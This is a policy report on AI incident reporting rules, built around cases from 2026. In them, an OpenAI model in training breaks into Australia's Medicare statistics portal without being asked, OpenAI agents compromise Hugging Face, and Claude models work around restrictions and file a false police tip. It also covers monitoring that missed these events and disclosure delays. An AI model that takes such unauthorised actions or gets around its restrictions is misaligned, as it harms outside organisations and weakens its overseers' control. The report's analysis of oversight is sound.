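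The event could still be reportable if the agents used deception. They may have done so if they disguised their traffic or deleted logs, but not if they simply found an unlocked route out of the test network and used it. The exception for tests wouldn't clearly apply, because the developer designed this test to elicit hacking, not deception. But the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not define. A careful lawyer could reasonably conclude that the event is not reportable.

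*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local in September, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both that law and the vetoed SB 1047, called the omission a mistake. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request.

The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. Their shorter reporting deadline would make no difference, because the time starts only once the developer believes a critical safety incident has occurred. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had yet clearly met the states' threshold.

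In the EU, lawyers can argue either way about whether the incident had to be reported. Nobody died, and a private company's servers are probably not critical infrastructure. A few hundred thousand dollars of damage may or may not be "serious harm to property". If the agents had copied personal data, there might also have been a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice gives signatories five days to report them, but the guidance is not binding and the code is voluntary. If the model was unreleased, the duty to report might not apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or development before they go on the market.

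On this evidence, Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, treat the same attack as reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office's response suggests it thinks the Act applies, but it is not a ruling.

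For US federal agencies, the break-in easily fits the voluntary definition of a control incident, and the White House would expect to hear of it at once, but neither the definition nor that expectation creates a legal duty to report it. The company whose servers the agents entered might have to disclose the breach if it were listed on a stock exchange and the damage were material, or if personal data had leaked.

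The FRONTIER Act would probably treat the incident as a loss of control and require a report within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either, and a developer could say it had regained control within minutes.

### The developer decides what counts

In all these regimes, the developer is usually the first to judge whether an event qualifies. None of the three state laws requires developers to record which incidents they decided not to report, or why. Kotz proposed a similar record for complaints at the SEC.

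None of them sets a time limit for detection, either. Each deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident, determines that one has occurred or learns enough to believe that one has. A developer that does not monitor its agents closely could take months to find an incident and still report it on time. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks avoids this by setting separate time limits for detection and notification.

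The penalties alone are too small to change a large company's decision. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will learn of an incident it did not report, its expected penalty in California is at most $200,000. Reporting the incident could lead to an investigation, bad publicity and lawsuits. Most companies want to obey the law, and if concealment came to light, the damage to a company's reputation would probably far exceed the fines. But it is often unclear how to classify an event, and the possible consequences of reporting then give companies a reason to choose the narrower reading of the rules.

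Whistleblowers provide one check. In California, a developer may not punish an employee whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

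Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates could help with one reason for silence that Milliken and colleagues found, the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Officers and directors must see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them of wrongdoing.

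Illinois's protections are nearly identical, but also let employees report to the state's emergency agency. New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, although other laws may protect employees there. These rules would give an employee little protection in the break-in case. If the event was below the reporting threshold, the developer broke no law by staying silent, and the other ground for protection requires a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

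Outsiders provide a weaker check. The company that suffered the break-in could report it through California's portal, but the office would have no duty to review the report. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they comply with their published safety frameworks. Each framework must explain how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so an auditor who reads the developer's incident files might notice one that looks misclassified.

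### The case for narrow definitions and the case against

Supporters of narrow definitions worry first that broad ones would produce too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tests a year and an agent crosses a limit in one test out of a thousand. If every crossing counted, that developer would file 1,000 reports a year, about four every working day, nearly all about harmless events. Full reporting of unexplained pneumonia would have overwhelmed China's laboratories for much the same reason. A definition based on deaths and dollar losses keeps the number of reports down and is easier to apply than one based on "loss of control".

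One specialist would need about half a year to sort these reports, as with the 1,000 signals in the earlier example. A state or federal department could afford that, though investigating the reports would take longer. The burden on developers is harder to estimate, since engineers would have to write the reports while still working out what had happened. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and a large developer can handle this work more easily than a small one.

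A second concern is that reports could expose trade secrets or compromise security. A useful report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, or explain how its safeguards work, so a collection of such reports would be valuable to a thief. The state laws keep reports out of public records and require the receiving body to consider these risks before sharing a report. This makes wide reporting safer, but reports could still leak.

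Legal exposure may be the most serious objection to a wider reporting duty. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which records what failed and when the company knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the safeguards it had before the Hugging Face hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). SB 53 gives companies that report incidents no safe harbour, and its text does not stop the Attorney General from using a report in such a case. Pilots who report to NASA have much better protection. Under SB 53's rules, a wider duty could produce more reports but less candid ones.

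The main argument against narrow definitions is that they mostly capture events the government would hear about anyway. If a model contributed to the deaths of more than 50 people, hospitals, police and journalists would know long before the 15-day deadline. The report would still help show that an AI model was involved, which might not be obvious. But according to SB 53's findings, timely reports should alert officials to "ongoing and emerging risks", and only the deception trigger can do that before anyone is harmed.

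A confidential report also causes no public alarm or evacuations, so the threshold for filing one should be low. That threshold would rise if each report carried a serious risk of a lawsuit, so the legal objection matters more than the objection about volume.

Not all of the largest developers still defend the narrow version. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

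## AI incidents of 2026 that were found or reported late

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the system behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had a record of the break-in by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

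The model took nothing very sensitive, and the definitions in the American state laws are narrow enough that OpenAI probably could have chosen not to report the incident. The case is unusually well documented because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. The table adds a few dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a news blog's summary of Guardian reporting, and from Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

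| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The model gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 1.5 |
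| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the weakness is real | 3 |
| 15 September | The team confirms it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 1 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 4 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details, and OpenAI briefs officials | 3 |
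| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 2 |

The model broke in on 18 June, US time, which is the date Albanese used. By the Australian calendar, his office heard of the break-in 92 days later. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 29 to send an email, and the government then took nine days to tell his office.

### What the model did

OpenAI had asked the model to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Such tasks train a model to find and interpret published statistics. This model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figure, it got into the private part of the portal and kept looking there. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation.

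The portal held totals, not patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He was worried because nobody had asked the model to break in.

OpenAI's statement covered four Australian organisations. The table's last column is a rough classification based on this report's definitions, not OpenAI's.

| Organisation | What OpenAI said its models did | Probable classification |
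|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, retrieved internal files, credentials and totals, and wrote files | Incident |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Obtained settings, logs and other technical data through a public mapping tool | Unclear |
| Victorian Department of Health | Retrieved settings and survey totals from a reporting system | Unclear, because it depends on what the agency meant to be accessible |
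| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that were apparently public, and failed in attempts to get around access controls | Near miss |

According to Information Age, the model tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. This near miss would have given anyone watching the run a clear warning before the break-in. If OpenAI had stopped the model then, it would have lost only one answer about skin medicines.

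### Fifty-four days before OpenAI noticed

After its agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and testing to see who else its agents had affected. In mid-August, that review found the Australian break-in.

The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so nobody could have read them all. Automatic checks can narrow the search, but even a very good one produces false alarms at this scale. If a check wrongly flagged one in a million of two billion runs, one person would need about a working year to read the 2,000 false alarms at an hour each. A large company can afford that. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), but that was for a search through old records under pressure. The volume explains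 why no person saw the June run, but not why no automatic check stopped a model that was writing files to a government server.

OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

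The Australian government did not notice the break-in either, although Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre. Albanese said an inquiry would look at how the country's security agencies had missed it. If OpenAI had not reviewed its records and admitted what it found, Australia might still not know. The company deserves some credit for coming forward, since it could have said nothing with little chance of being found out. But the delay was more serious because the government had no other source of information.

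### Twenty-nine days of investigation

OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. It said that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

By 12 August, OpenAI had little reason to delay a warning in case new evidence showed there was no danger. Its security team had documented the break-in, and only the extent was uncertain. Meanwhile, the weakness that the model had found was still open on a government server, where another intruder could have used it. Services Australia bore that risk but couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about. A short message in August saying where the weakness was would have let the agency fix it, even if everything else had to wait.

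OpenAI had some reason to check first. A company that warns organisations about activity it only half understands could alarm many of them over something harmless, and two of the four Australian cases are still unclear. OpenAI was also searching for other victims at the time. But these are reasons for caution in a public announcement. Security staff at one agency would have needed a few days to check a private warning, and they had to do that work in September anyway.

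OpenAI's account was still incomplete after the wait. In its email of 10 September, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. By 10 October it had also notified Australia about a sixth government site. Investigations of this kind keep turning up new facts, so a company that reports only when it has finished may wait a long time and still have to correct itself.

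If the reporting laws had covered the event, the deadlines, counted from 12 August, would have been 15 August under a 72-hour limit and 27 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after 27 August. But even a timely report under those laws would have gone to an American state office, not to the agency with the open server.

OpenAI also had a quicker route to the top of the Australian government. Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that month. According to the Guardian, Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the matter. Either the record had not reached Altman by then or he chose not to raise it. If it had not reached him, the report had stalled inside OpenAI before it stalled in Australia.

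### The public inbox

OpenAI sent the government a five-paragraph email, using an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The Guardian reported in October that the company had used AI to help write the email. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable".

The choice of address is more defensible than it sounds, because security researchers normally report website weaknesses to this kind of inbox, and the message did reach people who could fix the fault. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence.

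An inbox for tips is meant for outsiders who have noticed a security weakness, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had used one to get into a government system. The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff handled it as one. On 14 September Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives a "heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Technicians deal with vulnerabilities, whereas a foreign company's AI inside a government system is a matter for ministers. As with the Chilean navy's fax, the wording of the message affected how its recipients treated it.

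The email sat unread in the inbox for about a day and a half, less than 2% of the 92 days. The inbox probably had a larger effect on the following week, because staff who think they are checking a possible fault have no reason to call the prime minister's office.

### Nine days in Canberra

The cybersecurity team found the email on a Friday afternoon, during its daily check of the inbox. It began checking the weakness on Monday, and analysts at the 24-hour security centre worked on it that night. On Tuesday the team confirmed that the weakness was real, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate.

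The checking was quick, and it was sensible to do it before alerting senior officials, since a public inbox must receive many mistaken tips. The delay that followed is harder to explain. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until about four days after the confirmation. Services Australia did not take up OpenAI's offer of a briefing until 22 September, twelve days after the company made it. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident that they knew what the model had done until that briefing.

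The government also held back while it tried to understand the event. The released messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, after Albanese had spoken to Altman by phone. Even then, Albanese said he assumed the model had been researching medicine spending for commercial reasons. OpenAI's explanation that the model was doing a training task came out four days later.

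Judged by ordinary measures of severity, the intrusion would have given officials little reason to hurry. The model had taken no personal records, the agency could close the portal and move its data, and the model's owner was offering to help. The intrusion was unusual because no human had intended it, and a procedure built to catch criminals and foreign spies has no obvious place to record that. Wuhan's doctors, by contrast, had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause.

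### The government's review of itself

In September the government commissioned a rapid review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has since released the report.

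PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, although it calls the company's later cooperation constructive. It also finds that the government's procedures for managing cyber incidents work well against malicious attacks but "are not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether, or to what extent, the incident was new, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy and regulation. The review calls for technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator and other parts of government.

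The review was not independent, because the department carried it out with several other agencies, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, whose own handling was in question. Agencies reviewing themselves usually have reason to blame somebody else, which makes their criticism of the government's procedures more believable. They may also have been gentler on particular offices than an outsider would have been. Marles's summary in November was more positive than the report. He said it showed that Australia's cyber defences were already "really good".

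Two recommendations deal directly with reporting. PM&C asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and break-ins by AI agents. The Medicare case would qualify without any injury or large loss, which the American state laws require. The review also asks for ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses. Its example, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is protection for disclosures "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". These Australian rules restrict what officials may do with information that companies share about cyber attacks, so the proposal is a partial safe harbour.

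The review also recommends that officials consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which could discourage prompt reporting. The offence would apply when a company's model does harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. A developer that promptly reported a break-in could be supplying the first evidence against itself, unless the protection for disclosures also covered criminal cases. The review says that collaboration and accountability must work together, but its proposals leave this conflict for whoever drafts the law to resolve.

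Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something is a weak commitment, but ministers went further when they announced the recommendations. They promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies, including those that did not "rapidly" notify the government of incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet defined "rapidly" in hours or days. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

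A separate parliamentary committee, with members from both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, Xinhua reported. These experts could report problems without waiting for the company to decide to send an email, but only if the company's monitoring or their own searches had found them. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks fines can't work against companies this rich and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

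### Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face went differently, because the company was watching its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute in California, objected to the word "partnership". She said Hugging Face had found someone using bots to exploit its security weaknesses (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that played down how serious the event was.

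If Gebru is right about who found it, OpenAI's monitoring also missed this incident, at least at first. Hugging Face runs a technical platform and presumably watches its servers more closely than a government statistics office does. When a victim detects an intrusion itself, every later step is also shorter, because the developer can no longer choose whether to inform the victim.

The dispute here was over the report's content, which the EU's AI Office also found insufficient. A developer decides how much to include in its report, and can meet a deadline with one that gives officials no new information.

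The Medicare break-in happened about a month before the much more public incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. If OpenAI had found the break-in in June, it would have known that a model in training could and would break into an outside system, and it might have tightened its controls before the second incident. That is a guess, but the chance to make such corrections early is the usual reason for reporting minor incidents.

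### Anthropic's false police tip

On 6 October, at the same hearing as Kwon, Anthropic told the Australian committee that a review of its own records had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems. Three days later it published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

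In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably misled nobody. The police still called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If a detective had followed up the tip, they would have spent those two months on an invented lead.

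Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The harm alone would not justify such a strong measure, which suggests the company did not trust its monitoring to catch the next case quickly.

### Where the time went

The table compares the three incidents. A "decision by someone with authority" means a choice by a government or the company itself to warn, restrict or investigate.

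| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | July | July |
| Discovery | By 12 August, in a review of old runs | July, by Hugging Face according to Gebru | Within about two months, counting the time to report |
| Notice to those affected | 10 September | Hugging Face knew, and the public heard on 21 July | About two months after the tip |
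| Decision | 24 September, when Albanese made it public | The AI Office opened an investigation | Anthropic suspended live internet access and published its account on 9 October |
| Main source of delay | Late discovery, then a wait for a full investigation | No long delay, but a dispute over the content of the report | Late discovery or late reporting |

Late discovery caused the largest delay in the Medicare case and probably a large one in Philadelphia. In both cases, the model acted during work that the developer controlled and could have recorded in full, and the organisation the model reached did not raise the alarm. None of the deadlines in force would have shortened the delay in discovery.

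Australia lost 29 days because OpenAI chose to wait for a full investigation. This was the only delay OpenAI chose, and the only part of the 92 days that a strict deadline for developers would clearly have shortened.

It is hard to separate the delay caused by sending the email to the wrong address from the delay caused by the recipient's slow response. If OpenAI had telephoned the Australian Signals Directorate on 10 September, the technical check might still have taken until the 15th, but the prime minister's office would probably have known within a day or two. If the recipient had understood the email, it could have passed it upwards on the 11th. Together, the two faults caused a delay of at most nine days, and most of the public anger was about the email going to the wrong inbox.

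These three incidents are a small, skewed sample. They became public because OpenAI, Anthropic or a victim looked for them. A developer that never searched its old test runs would have no late reports.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers are often the first to notice a model behaving badly, and what they report depends on what they think will happen to them. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

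The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

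The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. A researcher who has a duty to talk to an outside evaluator might still share information the company told staff to keep confidential, and an employer might enforce a real rule more readily against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate without knowing what information was involved.

Whoever is right, researchers who see a colleague lose a job after a dispute over an evaluator may say less to evaluators, much as Ai Fen's reprimand gave other doctors in Wuhan a reason for caution. OpenAI could reduce that effect by stating exactly what staff may tell outside evaluators without asking permission. California's protections for employees don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

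## Which changes to AI incident reporting the evidence supports

A strict reporting deadline for developers would have shortened only one part of the delay in the Medicare case. Reforms also need to deal with the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in and the days Australian officials spent working out what the company's email meant.

Three sets of proposals cover most of the ideas. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research centre in September 2026, recommends that lawmakers in the US states and the EU

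1. make developers report near misses,
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use,
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses,
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something,
5. specify which data developers must preserve,
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, and
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

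The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took a narrower position in May, a month before the Medicare break-in, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The third plan, Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), proposed combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. They wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) when the United States had no serious legislation on the subject.

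| Question | GovAI | Frontier Model Forum | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers report near misses? | Yes | No, voluntary sharing usually suits them better | Compulsory reports for listed incidents, voluntary ones for the rest |
| Who finds the cause of a serious incident? | Independent investigators | Mainly the developer, with outside help | An independent agency |
| What else do officials need? | Proof that developers have fixed the fault | Staff and procedures for responding | Standard categories, so that they can compare reports |

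### A short notice before the investigation ends

OpenAI waited 29 days because it wanted to give a full account. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the American state laws encourage this kind of delay. Often only an investigation can show whether a model deceived its developer, or how far an event raised the risk of a catastrophe. The laws require a report only once these findings exist, although a report is meant to start the investigation that produces them. When a full report would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first. Wei and Heim also think a phased reporting duty may suit severe incidents.

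Japan's tsunami rules support this approach. For very large earthquakes, the first warning now goes out without wave heights, which follow later. The first notice of an AI incident could list which system the model reached, when it did so, whether it still had access, and whom to call.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that tight deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause produce premature and unreliable reports. That is true of a full report, but a short notice doesn't need a root cause. OpenAI waited, and its first email was still wrong about the credentials.

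Officials can also misread vague notices. In Chile, a minister took the navy's fax for a yellow alert, and in Canberra, staff treated OpenAI's email as a report of an ordinary software weakness. A standard form could prevent some of these mistakes by requiring the developer to state at the top that its own model had entered someone else's system.

The deadline for notifying an affected organisation should depend on whether it already knows about the incident. Arnold and Llerena would allow a relaxed timetable for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, so that engineers can contain the problem first. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, so it could already defend its servers. Services Australia, however, knew nothing until September. A developer that finds its model has been inside an unsuspecting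 organisation's system should tell that organisation within a day or so, even if its report to the government can wait longer.

### Near misses and events inside the company

The Medicare model's failed attempt on another Australian agency was a near miss by an unreleased model in training, so hardly any existing rule would have required a report. Tests of finished models would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model, and the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

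The best evidence that such reports are useful is what followed OpenAI's announcement in July. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. After news of one event, other companies had a reason to look and knew what to look for.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that near misses can matter for safety but prefers voluntary reporting. It argues that broad mandatory rules could bury important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the forum says this has led to concrete improvements. But the information goes to other members, which do not include Services Australia.

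Voluntary schemes also depend on companies wanting to join. American railway regulators copied the aviation system and had NASA collect the reports, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of the 23 left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete over knowledge more fiercely than airlines do, and they have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

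The forum's case for precise definitions is stronger. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers used unclear rules about defects to avoid handing over documents. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this gap. These cases are a reason to define near misses by things an engineer can check, such as a model using a password nobody gave it or sending data past a network restriction, but not a reason to leave near misses out.

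A compromise would require prompt reports of attempts to get into outsiders' systems and quarterly totals for everything else. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, which could be anonymous and combined. California's large developers already send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, so they could add a count of near misses without a new procedure.

### Sorting three thousand reports

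Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate that near misses may happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI developers caused ten harmful events a year and the 300-to-1 ratio held, the receiving body would get 3,010 reports a year, or about 12 every working day. If two people investigated each report for four weeks, it would need about 480 staff.

It could manage with six or seven if it sorted the reports first.

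| Stage | Reports | Time for each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sort | 3,010 | 10 minutes | 0.25 |
| Specialist check | 301 | One working day | 1.2 |
| Full investigation | 30 | Two people for four weeks | 4.8 |

In the quick sort, staff would pass on every harmful event and any near miss in which the model had touched an outsider's system, hidden what it did or got past the last safeguard. The remaining 2,709 reports would stay in a database. Investigations account for nearly all the cost, so the office can accept many reports as long as nobody expects it to investigate them all.

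The quick sort will miss some serious reports. Suppose that 30 of the near misses point to a serious future accident and the sort catches 24 of them. If staff then checked 100 of the remaining 2,709 reports at random, they would have only about a one in five chance of finding any of the other six. They would do better to look for repetition, since three companies reporting the same odd behaviour in a month is a warning sign even if each report looks trivial. No single developer can see that pattern, and the close calls near Washington's airport show that collecting reports in a database isn't enough.

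The ratio is very uncertain. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, 18% did minor harm and less than 1% did major harm. With between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one, the office would receive about 45 near misses a year instead of 3,000. For AI the ratio could also be far above 300, because developers carry out billions of runs and few do any damage. This uncertainty is a good reason to give agencies the power to adjust reporting rules as they learn, as Arnold and Llerena want.

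### A category for events nobody foresaw

Neither Australia's cyber procedures nor the American state laws provided for a model that broke into a government portal while looking up a statistic. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event is likely to change what the government knows about the risks, which would cover unexpected behaviour. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, also argued for incident reporting, partly as an early warning of larger harms.

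China's category for pneumonia of unknown cause is the nearest precedent. It helped once doctors knew what to look for, but many had never heard of it. An equivalent category for AI incidents would probably do no better if only companies' legal departments knew about it. Engineers would need regular training with examples, and the receiving body would need to reply when they used the category, because Wuhan's doctors saw no benefit in reporting.

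A duty to report anything surprising is also hard to enforce. Companies that dislike it could claim that nothing had surprised them, and nervous ones could report every odd result. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by making these reports voluntary and legally protected. Some companies would report nothing, but others would have somewhere to send strange cases.

### Reports that need no superior's approval

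In Wuhan, hospital heads and officials had to approve reports, and doctors who spoke without permission were punished. AI laboratories present a similar risk because the staff who run the tests see the first signs of a problem, but managers and lawyers decide what to disclose. The dismissals at OpenAI have made sharing information outside the lab a sensitive subject. California's protection for employees would probably not have covered a report of the Medicare break-in.

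Lawmakers could extend that protection to any event that meets the federal definition of a control incident, and specify whom staff may tell, including outside evaluators. This would leave less room for arguments about what counts as a breach of trust. A single engineer may misread a harmless test or expose trade secrets, but reporting confidentially to a government office limits the risk to trade secrets, and that office could usually clear up a misreading by calling the company.

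A direct route adds work, as the calculation with five superiors showed, so it would work best alongside the company's own reports, mostly for cases in which an employee thinks managers have a reason to hold something back. It would not have helped with the Medicare delay before August, since there is no sign that any employee knew.

### One receiving body with its own deadline

The industry and its critics largely agree that reporting does little good unless the recipient can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond, and Arnold and Llerena say that leaving information in a state agency with little authority brings the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. Reporting duties can also multiply. In American cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.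 AI developers could soon have to report to three states, the European Commission and a federal office.

A single national office could take the first notice and pass it on to the others. But if it were the wrong office or had too few people, every report would go astray. Continuing to send copies to the states is an easy safeguard against that.

None of the three state laws gives officials a deadline for acting on a report. A useful rule would give a named official a set time, such as three working days, to decide whether to warn someone, investigate, ask for specific information or close the case, and to write down the reason. Kotz proposed a similar record for the SEC. The time should run from the report's arrival, because if it ran from when the office classified the report as serious, staff could delay the classification, much as supervisors postponed Silicon Valley Bank's rating.

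A named official who fears blame may wait for certainty or pass everything upwards. In Chile, a court convicted only the shift chief, although several offices had failed. To reduce that fear, officials should be allowed to wait if they give a reason and a date for looking again, and any later inquiry should judge the reason by what they knew at the time. There is little direct evidence that deadlines for officials work, and Thailand's three-hour rule doesn't settle the question.

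The same rule could apply inside the developer. A named manager would have to decide within a few days whether an event was reportable, and keep a record of the decisions not to report. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could then check that record.

### Protection for those who report early

The lack of a safe harbour in California's law gives developers a reason not to report incidents, and Matias and Zhang think New York's law also discourages some organisations from reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the aviation system's two million reports also suggest that legal protection encourages reporting.

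A safe harbour could protect careless companies at the expense of the people they harm. Wei and Heim also describe research suggesting that accountability works. Requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

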